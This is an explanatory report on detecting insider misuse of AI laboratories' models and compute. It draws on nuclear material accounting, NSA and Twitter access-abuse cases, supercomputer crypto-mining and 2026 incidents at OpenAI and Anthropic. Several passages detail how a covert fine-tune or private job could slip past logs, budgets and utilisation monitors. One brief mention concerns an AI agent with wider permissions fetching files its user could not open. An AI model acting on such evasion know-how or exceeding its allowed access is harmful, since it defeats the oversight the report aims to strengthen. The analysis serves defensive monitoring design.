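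Environmental sampling works even when there is no stock of nuclear material to measure. Inspectors wipe equipment or walls with very clean cotton cloths, and a laboratory searches the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show the enrichment level of the uranium it came from. If a plant claims to enrich only to 5%, for instance, a particle at 60% needs explaining, even if the rest of that uranium left years ago. Inspectors work in pairs and can swipe their own hands and clothes before they enter, in case they have brought particles from somewhere else. In 2023 the IAEA collected 600 environmental samples and 565 samples of nuclear material.

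This method is strong because people who process nuclear material shed particles whether they mean to or not, and would struggle to find and remove them all. For an insider with access to a log, tampering with it is much easier than removing all those particles.

### What running a model uses up

The material balance relies on uranium being conserved. Dissolving, grinding or moving it does not change how much there is, so a gram missing from one place must be in another. (Reactors do turn uranium into other elements, but engineers can calculate how much they convert.) Smirnov's theft left a deficit that Luch could have found, but he escaped notice because Luch tolerated large losses and did not measure its waste.

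Running a model creates no deficit, because the software reads the weights without changing them, however many private questions an employee asks. Fine-tuning a private copy also leaves the original unchanged. Altering the shared model changes some of the weights, but typically not their number or the file size. Even theft would pass a stock check, since the thief takes a copy. A laboratory's monitoring for large outgoing files serves the same purpose as the radiation detectors that Luch lacked, but it doesn't detect covert use, because the weights never leave the laboratory.

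A laboratory that kept a strict list of its checkpoints could sometimes detect a private fine-tune through a stock check, because the fine-tune leaves an extra file. But if the insider deletes the file first, the count will be correct. Altering an existing checkpoint doesn't change the count either, so detecting it calls for something more like a seal. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, can serve as one.

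Computing uses up electricity and chip time, which are the closest things a laboratory has to uranium. While a chip runs a private job, it can't do other work. An outsider may hold some of the figures, because power companies meter the electricity they sell.

Nuclear inspectors already use a comparable measurement. At some research reactors, instruments record the temperature and flow of the coolant, from which the IAEA can calculate how much power the reactor has produced. Inspectors can compare the result with the operator's account of how the reactor was run, which can reveal whether it has been used to make undeclared nuclear material. A laboratory would need a similarly reliable account of what its chips should have been doing, but research is hard to predict because jobs crash, people repeat experiments and chips sit idle. Fifty chips borrowed overnight from a cluster of ten thousand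 would add at most half a percent to the night's use, and probably nobody would question it.

An insider could also copy Smirnov more closely by finishing an experiment with less chip time than was approved and using the rest for a private job. The total would match the approval, and so would the electricity bill. Software can count a laboratory's chip time job by job, far more precisely than anyone at Luch could weigh powder. But the count, like a cloud provider's bill, does not show what each job was for.

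Tampering may not require any extra computing. If someone replaces a few hundred examples in a dataset before a scheduled training run, the laboratory uses no more chips or electricity than it had planned.

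## Staff at the NSA and Twitter who misused access they had been given

When an employee uses a model for private purposes, the main evidence is an entry in a log, much as it is when someone looks up an ex-girlfriend in a work database. At the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, staff spied on their partners. At Twitter, two employees looked up the account details of people who criticised the Saudi government. Both organisations logged searches, but most of the known misuse was discovered in other ways.

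### Twelve cases at the NSA

Senator Charles Grassley asked the NSA how often its staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. The agency's inspector general (2013) replied in September 2013 that there had been 12 confirmed cases since January 2003. He also had two open investigations and one more allegation under review.

At least eight of the 12 cases involved a spouse, a lover or an ex. *How NSA Spies Abused Their Powers to Snoop on Girlfriends, Lovers* (Gallagher, 2013) reports that staff called this "LOVEINT", a play on agency terms such as SIGINT, for signals intelligence. Some searched communications that the NSA had already collected. Others "tasked" a phone number, which set the system to collect its calls. One woman who suspected her husband of an affair tasked a foreign number she had found in his phone, and the system collected his calls. In one of the other cases,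 a serviceman searched a country's phone numbers to help him learn the language.

| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The employee disclosed it, or a polygraph test revealed it | 5 | A man collected his foreign girlfriend's calls for about a month to see whether she might get him into trouble |
| Someone reviewed the search logs | 4 | A serviceman searched for his wife's communications |
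| The NSA's compliance office reported it | 1 | A man searched for his girlfriend's number many times, and once for his own name |
| A woman suspected that her lover was listening to her calls | 1 | He had tasked nine foreign women's numbers over about five years |
| The letter does not say | 1 | An employee targeted three foreign women between 2001 and 2003 |

A polygraph records signs of stress, such as pulse and breathing, while an examiner asks questions. One man who had looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004 did not confess until 2011, before a routine polygraph test. The prospect of being tested may have influenced him more than the machine's ability to detect lies. AI laboratories could not easily use the same method, because US law generally bars private employers from giving their staff polygraph tests.

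Seven of the 12 resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them. (The Associated Press' *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) overstates this as "nearly every case".) The others received penalties ranging from a written reprimand to a loss of rank with two months on half pay. Investigators referred at least six cases to the Justice Department, which had prosecuted none, according to the national security blog emptywheel (2013). The blog also estimated that half the culprits worked for other agencies that had access to the NSA's systems.

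### What the log reviews caught

The log reviews that detected misuse did so quickly. On his first day with access in 2005, a serviceman searched for six email addresses belonging to an ex-girlfriend, and reviewers found the searches four days later. He said he had wanted to practise. In the other three cases that log reviews exposed, the letter gives the same year for the search and its discovery.

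However, the ex-girlfriend was a "US person", a category that covers American citizens and permanent residents. The NSA's rules restrict searches about US persons whatever the analyst's reason. Of the other three cases, one involved a target's relative in the United States and another involved a serviceman's wife, who was in the military herself. A reviewer could question such searches without knowing about the analyst's private life.

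Spying on foreigners was the NSA's job, so its system treated searches for them differently from searches for US persons. When the man who confessed in 2011 tried to search for his own home number, the system blocked him because the number belonged to a US person, but it showed him his foreign girlfriend's call records. All seven cases that surfaced through a confession, a polygraph, a complaint or an unstated route mainly concerned foreigners or foreign numbers.

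The letter does not explain what caught the reviewers' attention, so this is only a likely reading of 12 cases. The cases caught by log reviews all date from 2005 or later, and the NSA may simply have become better at reviewing. But five of the 12 cases depended on what employees said about themselves, so colleagues who said nothing may have escaped notice.

### Two Twitter employees and a Saudi official

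Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah in 2013. Abouammo managed relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa, and Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running. Both used an internal tool called Profile Viewer that let them see users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can help identify or locate someone.

It is unclear how far Abouammo's job justified this access. FBI agent Letitia Wu stated in her *Criminal Complaint* of November 2019 that neither man needed to see private user data. But the trial court's order, published with the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), explains that Twitter gave managers like Abouammo the tool to assess complaints and requests to verify accounts. Alzabarah's access was harder to justify, as a Twitter security engineer told the FBI that it may have been "grandfathered", or left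 over from an earlier arrangement.

In December 2014 Abouammo met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to the Saudi prince Mohammed bin Salman, in London. Binasaker gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with more than a million followers that accused the royal family of corruption. A week later Abouammo looked up the account's private details, and he did so again on six more days over the next ten weeks. Binasaker paid him $100,000 in February 2015 and the same amount twice more after he left Twitter that May.

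Alzabarah looked up far more accounts. On 14 May 2015 he flew across the country to see Binasaker's circle near Washington and stayed for less than 12 hours. According to Wu, he started looking up accounts a week later and had viewed the data of more than 6,000 users by mid-November. He viewed about 5,502 of them on a single day, 14 June. He continued while on approved leave in Saudi Arabia.

According to a New York Times report cited by the Ninth Circuit, Twitter received a warning from outside the company in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah. Managers confronted him on 2 December, more than six months after his searches began. He admitted looking at the accounts but claimed he did so only out of curiosity. They took his laptop and escorted him out. The next day he flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter and emailed his resignation from the plane.

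Once the FBI was investigating, it could compare Twitter's logs with records that neither man controlled. On 6 June 2015, for example, Alzabarah looked up four accounts within half an hour, and that afternoon Binasaker saved a note with details of the same four users. Legitimate requests to Twitter from Saudi police don't account for everything in the note. The police had asked for data on only two of the four users, and the note gave the last login of one of those two as 6 June, which was after Twitter had answered the request about him.

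The evidence against Abouammo was thinner because he and Binasaker used WhatsApp, and investigators could not recover their encrypted messages. The trial judge found no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed on what he saw, but plenty of circumstantial evidence, such as the payments and the timing of his searches. He weakened his own case in October 2018, when FBI agents visited his home in Seattle. He told them he had an invoice for consulting work, went upstairs and emailed it to them about half an hour later. The file's metadata showed that he had created it while they waited.

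In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including fraud, money laundering and acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him on five others. The judge sentenced him to 42 months. In 2024 the appeal court upheld the convictions but threw out the sentence because the judge had used an outdated measure to calculate the victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). In *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors should have tried the false-invoice charge in Seattle instead of California.

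### Adding a purpose to the log

A search log usually records who searched, when, and for what, but not why. When Abouammo looked up an account that had impersonated a Saudi official, his log entry would have looked like one from an honest manager handling a complaint, especially since Binasaker had complained about the account. Alzabarah's searches for 5,502 users in one day should have stood out if anyone was checking the logs.

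Some systems could also lack logs. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security from 2020 to 2022, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that about half of the company's 10,000 employees had access to live systems and user data, and that nobody logged what engineers did in those systems. His complaint concerned a later period, and Twitter had records of both men's Profile Viewer searches. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs for AI laboratories, which would stop an insider from deleting an entry but would not show why she ran the query.

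One remedy is to make staff record a reason before each search, ideally with the number of a complaint or project that a reviewer can check. Someone with no genuine task then has to lie in writing. This would have hindered Alzabarah, but it might not have stopped Abouammo from viewing the impersonator's account, because he could have cited Binasaker's complaint. False alarms come from honest staff who rush, enter the wrong number or write "testing" every time.

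Software can also compare searches with job duties. An engineer whose work doesn't involve individual accounts should rarely open one, let alone while on leave. This comparison suits stable jobs best, because it would also flag an engineer fixing an unusual fault, someone covering for a sick colleague, or a new recruit whose job description was out of date. Since December 2015 Twitter has used job duties to restrict access, according to Wu. This avoids some of these alarms but can lock people out when they have a good reason to look.

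In random review, a reviewer picks searches at random and asks the employees who made them to justify them, so nobody has to predict what misuse looks like. If the reviewer checks a share r of all searches and an insider makes n improper ones, the chance of picking at least one of these is 1 − (1 − r)^n. At a review rate of 1%, someone who makes ten improper searches, roughly as many as investigators documented for Abouammo, has a 9.6% chance of being questioned about one. For someone who makes 6,000, it is practically certain. However, nearly every employee the reviewer questions will be innocent, and a guilty one may give a plausible explanation.

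A laboratory has one advantage over the NSA and Twitter because its log of a conversation with a model can include everything the employee typed, whereas a search for a phone number reveals little about its purpose. If an employee pastes in a company's accounts and asks which shares to buy, the reviewer can read that. However, people who test models are supposed to ask strange and alarming things, so an explanation such as "I was testing whether it could do financial analysis" might well be true.

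### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Neither the NSA nor Twitter has published the totals needed to calculate what share of alarms would be false for its own staff, so the following numbers are invented.

Suppose 1,000 employees each make 1,000 searches a year, and 100 of those million searches are improper. One check flags 90% of improper searches and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones. A second, independent check flags 50% of improper searches and also wrongly flags 1% of proper ones.

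| | Improper searches | Proper searches | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All searches | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the first check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both checks | 45 | about 100 | 31% |

With the first check alone, reviewers face about 112 alarms for each genuine one. Reviewing every alarm, at ten minutes each, would occupy one person full-time for a year. After a hundred innocent explanations, the reviewer may become as incurious as the staff who cleared Kerviel's alerts at Société Générale. Requiring both checks to agree makes the work manageable but misses 55 of the 100 improper searches. In practice, the two checks would probably not be independent, since an engineer doing unusual but honest work might trigger both.

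Counting alarms by employee can help more than refining the checks. In this example, an honest employee triggers the first check about ten times a year. If one person made all 100 improper searches, she would trigger it about 99 times and stand out. But if 100 people each made one, they would average about 11 alarms instead of ten, and nobody could pick them out. Alzabarah's searches were like those of the single heavy offender. This method is much less likely to find the NSA employee who looked up his girlfriend once, out of curiosity, or a laboratory employee who asks a model one private question.

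### *Van Buren* and the open gate

Misusing authorised access isn't necessarily a computer crime. Prosecutors won Abouammo's conviction without using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Act punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer, but the Supreme Court read that phrase narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a man named Albo for a loan, falsely claiming that he needed more than $15,000 for his son's medical bills. Albo recorded him and took the recording to a detective. According to the legal archive Oyez, the FBI then arranged for Albo to ask Van Buren to find out whether a certain woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren looked her up in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for this purpose.

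Lower courts had disagreed about such insiders, according to *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*. The Supreme Court sided with Van Buren, six to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to him, whatever his motive. In the Court's own illustration, quoted by the law firm Fisher Phillips, someone who may open Folder Y does not break this law by taking information from it for a prohibited purpose, but he does if he gets into Folder X, to which he has no access. The Court described the test as whether the gates are up or down. Justice Amy Coney Barrett warned that the government's reading would criminalise a "breathtaking amount" of activity, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*.

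A password clearly closes a gate, but in a footnote the Court declined to decide whether limits in a contract or workplace policy can too. The Cato Institute points out that a policy alone might therefore still count as a gate. Zhao (2023) has proposed that an offender should have to get past two gates instead of one. A guest post on a law blog, *The CFAA “Gates-Up-or-Down” Metaphor Is Baffling Courts*, says the metaphor has confused courts.

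An engineer who uses an unreleased model to choose shares appears to have authorized access to it, as Van Buren had to the police database. A rule that she may use the model only for work looks much like the police rule that the Court found insufficient to make his use a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If she used a colleague's password to reach a version she was not allowed to run, the Act would probably apply. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that staff have been told not to touch but that no technical barrier protects. The question could be harder still if she asked an AI agent with wider permissions than her own to fetch documents, as an OpenAI engineer allegedly did in 2026, since the agent could reach files that she could not open herself.

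The folders discussed in *Van Buren* contain information that existed before anyone opened them, whereas a model generates its answer when the engineer asks. A court might still treat that answer as information obtained from a computer, but *Van Buren* did not have to consider the question. The case also did not concern the part of the Act that punishes intentional damage to data, which would matter more in a case of tampering.

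Other laws can fill some of the gap. The Cato Institute notes that taking a bribe is illegal whatever its purpose, and prosecutors used the payments to Abouammo to build charges of fraud and money laundering. The engineer's share trades might break securities law. But an employee who uses a model for her own ends, without being paid by an outsider or trading shares, may have broken only her employer's rules. This affects detection as well as punishment. The FBI obtained phone records and searched private accounts with a court's approval because it was investigating a crime. A laboratory that suspects only a breach of policy has no such power, so it may be unable to get the records that might settle the matter.

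### People who suspected that someone was watching

Sometimes the person an insider is spying on notices first. The longest-running scheme in the NSA letter ended because a foreign woman who worked for the US government told a colleague she thought her lover was listening to her calls, and the colleague reported it. The woman had no access to the logs and could not have proved it herself, but her suspicion gave investigators a name and a reason to look. They found he had been targeting women's phone numbers for surveillance since about 1998.

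In September 2015 the owner of the @mujtahidd account reported that someone had hacked it, and Twitter replied that the account did appear to have been compromised. Alzabarah had looked it up that day and the day before. Wu does not say whether the owner's report was related to Alzabarah's searches or prompted Twitter to check them, and Twitter did not confront him until December. Checking which staff had recently looked up that one account would have been quick. It would also have avoided the base-rate problem, because the reviewer would have started with a victim instead of a million searches.

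Victims may also find out too late. One Saudi dissident sued Twitter for negligence over the theft of his data, but an appeals court ruled in 2024 that he had missed the deadline (Law360, *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Saudi Dissident's Suit Over Twitter Info Theft*, 2024).

An AI laboratory would have such witnesses if an employee used a model to search customers' conversations or break into someone's email. They might notice that a stranger knew too much about them, or see a login they did not recognise. An engineer who asks a model to study published accounts isn't watching anyone, so there is nobody to complain.

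## Private use of shared supercomputers

Even an insider who spies on nobody uses a computer that somebody paid for. In the 2010s, people in the United States, Russia and Australia secretly used research institutions' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The institutions found out, but no published account of these cases attributes the discovery to a computing budget.

The cryptocurrency Bitcoin relies on a shared public list of payments. To add a batch, a computer guesses numbers until one of them, combined with the batch, gives a hash below a set threshold. The miner whose computer succeeds receives new bitcoins. Because guessing is the only way to succeed, a miner's expected income depends on how many machines he runs and for how long.

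### Three cases of secret mining

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds supercomputers that researchers may use for approved projects. One researcher mined bitcoin on two of them. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report* (2014) put the cost of the computing at over $150,000 and the value of the coins at $8,000 to $10,000.

According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), a researcher mined bitcoin on supercomputers at two NSF centres where he was an authorised user. Staff at one centre noticed one weekend that his account had an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and checked whether somebody had stolen his login. He told them he had started the processes for his research, but they established that he was mining and warned the other NSF centres. The second centre then found that he had been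 mining there from his home and office computers in another state. His own institution discovered that he had used its machines to mine Litecoin.

He had therefore mined at three institutions, and only one noticed without a tip. The second centre could trace the activity to his account once it knew whom to look for, so it already had useful records but nobody had examined them. He may also have tried to hide by reaching one supercomputer through a mirror site in Europe. If that was the foreign connection the first centre saw, his attempt to hide led to his detection.

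Both centres froze his accounts and those of his whole research group. The inspector general recommended barring him from federal funding for three years, but found too little evidence of criminal intent (NSF Office of Inspector General, 2014). Like Van Buren with the police database, he had permission to use the computers, but not for this purpose. He eventually agreed to a voluntary exclusion and community service. The government kept his roughly 78 bitcoins while their price rose sharply, and their sale returned almost $820,000 to the NSF (NSF Office of Inspector General, *Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2018), more than five times the cost of the computing.

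Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, hired Jonathan Khoo as an IT contractor in January 2018. His work archiving data and supporting software gave him access to servers and supercomputers. iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer* reports that a magistrate found he had installed mining software and run 2,903 command scripts on two high-performance computers. He made A$9,422 in just over a month. CSIRO estimated that the lost capacity cost it A$76,668. Other organisations, including the Royal Australian Navy and a heart research institute, used the same computers.

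CSIRO called the police after it detected a "serious impairment" of its systems, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020). Officers searched Khoo's home in March 2018, and he admitted his guilt almost immediately. He received a 15-month sentence to serve in the community, including 300 hours of unpaid work. His offence was modifying data without authorisation, which might not cover an engineer who only typed questions into a model.

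The third case was in Sarov, a closed Russian city whose nuclear centre built the first Soviet atomic bomb. In 2018 the centre confirmed an "unsanctioned attempt" by staff to use its computers for private purposes, including cryptocurrency mining. BBC News' *Russian nuclear scientists arrested for 'Bitcoin mining plot'* described the computer as a one-petaflop machine, capable of 1,000 trillion calculations a second, and said the centre kept it off the internet for security. According to the Russian news service Mash, the suspects' attempt to connect it to the internet alerted the security department.

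They had probably been mining for some time by then. A defence lawyer said his clients had written software to avoid detection and had obtained some bitcoins before they were caught (The Moscow Times, *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab*, 2019). According to court materials, they mined between May and September 2017, mostly at night and on unused computers (The Moscow Times, *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab*, 2019). It is unclear whether those computers included the institute's supercomputer. The court's press service mentioned unused work computers on the institute's local network (Meduza, *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies*, 2019).

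Estimates of the damage range from about $15,600 to $17,700. None of these accounts gives the men's earnings. The court fined Denis Baykov about $7,000 and gave Andrei Shatokhin a four-year suspended sentence. It sentenced Andrei Rybkin, whom it also convicted of spreading a computer virus, to three years and three months in a penal colony (Meduza says three years).

Mining on these machines cost far more than it earned. The NSF researcher's computing cost 15 to 19 times what his coins were worth when he was caught, and Khoo's cost about eight times what he made. Neither man was paying for the computing, so even a poor return was worthwhile to them. An AI laboratory could likewise lose expensive computing time to an employee whose private project is worth very little.

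### How a cluster records its work

A computing cluster is a group of connected machines that many people share. Users normally submit each piece of work, called a job, to a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and starts each one on free machines when its turn comes. In an AI laboratory, most of the important machines contain accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models.

The scheduler records who submitted each job, how many accelerators it used, and when it started and stopped. Computing budgets are usually set in accelerator-hours, the number of accelerators multiplied by the hours they run. A manager might allow a project 50,000 accelerator-hours for three months, and the scheduler subtracts the accelerator-hours used by each job that names the project. Separate monitoring software measures how busy each accelerator is (its utilisation) and how much power it draws.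 The electricity meter measures the total for the building.

| Record | What a reviewer can learn | What the reviewer still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler entry | Whose account ran the job, when, and on how many accelerators | Whether the job's name and project are honest |
| Project budget | Whether the project has used more time than managers approved | Whether all the approved time went to the project |
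| Utilisation | Which accelerators were working, and how hard | Who will benefit from the work |
| Power draw | Roughly how much computing took place | Which person or project it was for |

Comparing two of these records can expose some private jobs without judging their purpose. If the scheduler lists an accelerator as free but the monitor shows it under heavy load, somebody has probably bypassed the queue. There should normally be almost no such accelerators, so even a few would stand out. At Sarov, this check might have exposed mining on unused computers at night, unless the miners' software also falsified the monitor's readings. The comparison would not expose a job that went through the queue under a false description.

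A scheduler can also save the command that started a job, including the program, the dataset and the model checkpoint, which helps a reviewer work out the job's purpose. A reviewer who finds cryptocurrency mining software needs little further explanation. But an employee who fine-tunes a private model would use the same program as her colleagues, so the reviewer would have to open the dataset and ask why she chose it.

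### A private job among 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 accelerators, which supply 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day. An employee who runs a private job on 64 of them for a day uses 1,536 accelerator-hours, or 0.064% of the total.

Suppose 5% of the fleet's time is idle, lost to failed jobs, or unlabelled. That is 120,000 accelerator-hours, about 78 times what her job used. This total alone gives the laboratory no reason to suspect her. The electricity meter wouldn't reveal her job either, because a warm afternoon could change cooling power by more than the job uses.

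Reducing the unexplained share helps slowly:

| Share of fleet time unexplained | Accelerator-hours a day | Compared with the private job |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 120,000 | 78 times as large |
| 1% | 24,000 | 16 times as large |
| 0.1% | 2,400 | 1.6 times as large |
| 0.05% | 1,200 | Smaller |

The laboratory would have to explain more than 99.9% of its computing before the private job exceeded what was left.

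The laboratory could instead watch for a change in the unexplained total. But that total varies from day to day, and the variation can hide a small job, much as measurement error can hide a small theft of plutonium. Suppose the daily total has a standard deviation of 12,000 accelerator-hours and each day's variation is independent. If the employee repeated her job every day, the accumulated excess would take about 550 days to reach three times the standard deviation of the accumulated total. Even then, the laboratory would need to know the average from before she started.

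Recording usage for each job makes private use much easier to detect than recording only a total. Of the 120,000 accelerator-hours, suppose 84,000 were idle, 30,000 went to failed jobs and 6,000 went to unlabelled jobs. The laboratory can check the idle time against the utilisation records and ask the owners of the failed jobs what went wrong. If the private job is unlabelled, it makes up about a quarter of the 6,000 unlabelled hours. A reviewer could question everyone who submitted an unlabelled job that day.

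The laboratory could also make the scheduler refuse jobs without a project label. The employee would then probably name her own project. If that project has a weekly budget of 20,000 accelerator-hours, her job takes 7.7% of it. A colleague who knows how many hours the planned experiments should take might notice the difference. But if the project was not going to use its whole budget, she could hide the job in the unused hours, as Smirnov hid his thefts in the permitted losses.

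### Why mining is easier to notice

A miner needs a lot of computing over a long period because each guess has only a tiny chance of earning anything. He also needs an outside connection to learn about new payments and report successful guesses. Such connections drew attention to the NSF researcher and, if Mash was right, to the Sarov staff. At CSIRO, the load on shared machines led to Khoo's discovery. Finally, the miner has to receive payment through the currency network, and Bitcoin's public list records the payment even if it does not name him.

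An employee who asks a model a private question may not need to submit a computing job of her own. The laboratory already runs the model on a group of accelerators for many users at once. The scheduler may record that whole service, which can run for weeks, as a single entry that doesn't list individual questions. Her request adds a few seconds of work to machines that are already busy. If the laboratory logs conversations, the log could show what she asked, but the computing records would not.

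A small fine-tune normally creates a job, though it may be very short. Fine-tuning a modest model on about 1,000 examples, the number in the experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, might take eight accelerators three hours. A larger model would need more. The employee can keep the finished weights on the laboratory's own storage, so she needs no outside connection. She also needs no payout if she wants the model itself.

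The following examples use the same fleet of 100,000 accelerators and an assumed cost of $2 per accelerator-hour.

| Private job | Accelerator-hours | Share of the fleet's time on those days | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 accelerators for 3 hours | 24 | 0.001% | $48 |
| 64 accelerators for a day | 1,536 | 0.064% | $3,072 |
| 1,000 accelerators for a week | 168,000 | 1% | $336,000 |
| 5,000 accelerators for 30 days | 3,600,000 | 5% | $7.2 million |

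The $48 job would go unnoticed in almost any project's budget. A laboratory that investigated every discrepancy of that size would spend far more on staff time than it recovered. However, the cost of the computing is a poor guide to the harm a private model could do. The three mining cases can't be used to estimate how often such small jobs happen, because they include only people who used enough computing, or made unusual enough connections, to be noticed.

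The week-long job is much harder to hide. It costs more than twice as much as the NSF researcher's mining, and it takes 1,000 accelerators away from colleagues who may be waiting in the queue. Even if they don't suspect wrongdoing, they may ask why their experiments haven't started, and their complaints could prompt someone to check the scheduler's records, much as the impaired systems at CSIRO led to Khoo being identified.

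A month on 5,000 accelerators would use as much time as the unexplained 5% in the earlier example. An ordinary engineer would struggle to charge that to an existing project without exceeding its budget. A senior executive might be able to approve a new budget under a misleading name. The hours would then match the approval, and the overspending alarm would never sound. Finding the job would depend on whether anyone outside the executive's control could ask to see the results.

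## Two 2026 cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly used AI tools to help him bug an executive conference room. Six months earlier, outsiders had reportedly used Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Neither case shows that anyone tampered with a model, but both are relevant to covert use because the first known warning in each came from a source other than prompt logs.

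### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States, joined OpenAI in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI determined that the device had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. The device was a small circuit board with a microphone, a model that Amazon sells for $24, and OpenAI recovered no files from its memory card (L.A. Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*).

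Staff found it during a security sweep, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. The room had no camera, so they had no footage of anyone installing it. However, cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and he had no authority to attend meetings there.

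OpenAI then put a camera in the room. The FBI says the camera filmed Alfozan entering the room on 5 October and looking behind the television. At about the same time, staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder (The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*). Agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh with his wife and baby on one-way tickets. His lawyer said he had booked the trip in advance and was not a flight risk.

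### What he allegedly asked the AI tools

Prosecutors describe two sets of questions. In the first, they allege, Alfozan used an AI tool that OpenAI provided for its staff to ask, before 28 September, about building addresses, meeting rooms and their capacities, calendars, and where senior leaders worked and met outside partners. Later filings added questions about Saudi Arabia. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, he had looked for internal documents about executives' visits to the country and tried to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

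Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, identifies the tool as OpenAI's Codex. It says Alfozan repeatedly asked about meetings with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and with the Saudi communications ministry. He allegedly searched for information about a visit by ministry officials on 9 September, then tried to find out what had happened at the meeting, including from Slack messages. If he did this to prepare to record meetings secretly, it was covert use of a model.

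The second set came from a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used it to ask how to build a continuous recorder, make it respond to speech, listen remotely and encrypt the memory card. The account shared several identifiers with Alfozan's own, according to an FBI statement reported in The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*.

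Some of the prompts from 27 and 28 September included the recorder's MAC address, a number that identifies a piece of network hardware. Very few people would have known that number, so it connects the account to the recorder much more firmly than the general questions about how to build one, which thousands of hobbyists might ask. It doesn't prove who was typing, however.

The public filing does not name the chatbot. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI held the record. If it was a competitor's product, the record was held by an outside company with no stake in the dispute. In either case, Alfozan could not have altered the provider's copy, although users can sometimes delete a conversation.

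OpenAI says it used its own models to understand the device and trace it to an employee. Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI's spy device investigation faces expert skepticism*, thinks people did the important work and that stored chats may have supplied the real evidence. He has no inside knowledge of the investigation, but the MAC address makes his suggestion about stored chats plausible.

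| Evidence | Who held it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The recorder | OpenAI, which found it | Who installed it, and what it recorded |
| Office camera footage | OpenAI | Who installed the recorder, since no camera covered the room at the time |
| Questions to the staff AI tool | OpenAI | Why he asked them |
| Prompts from his wife's account | A chatbot provider the public filing does not name | Who typed them |
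| Audio files and photographs | Alfozan, until investigators obtained them | Whether he meant to give them to anyone |

### Recordings, but no spying charge

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, but not with espionage or theft of trade secrets. The charge carries a sentence of up to five years, and he has pleaded not guilty.

They have nevertheless emphasised his Saudi contacts. In an 18 October memorandum, described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, they said he had often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who was urging him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom. He allegedly agreed, but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested. His phone also contained photographs of at least one other hidden recorder. The next day, magistrate judge Alex Tse refused to release him because he might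 not return to court.

In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. His lawyers relied on that statement when they asked again for bail. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC).

On 23 November they disclosed that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September. Many of these recordings included discussion of "what may be trade secrets". Alfozan appeared to have sorted the files by date and renamed them by subject. He had kept AI-generated transcripts of some and apparently uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. His phone contained a photograph of a confidential document that seemed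 to set out the terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

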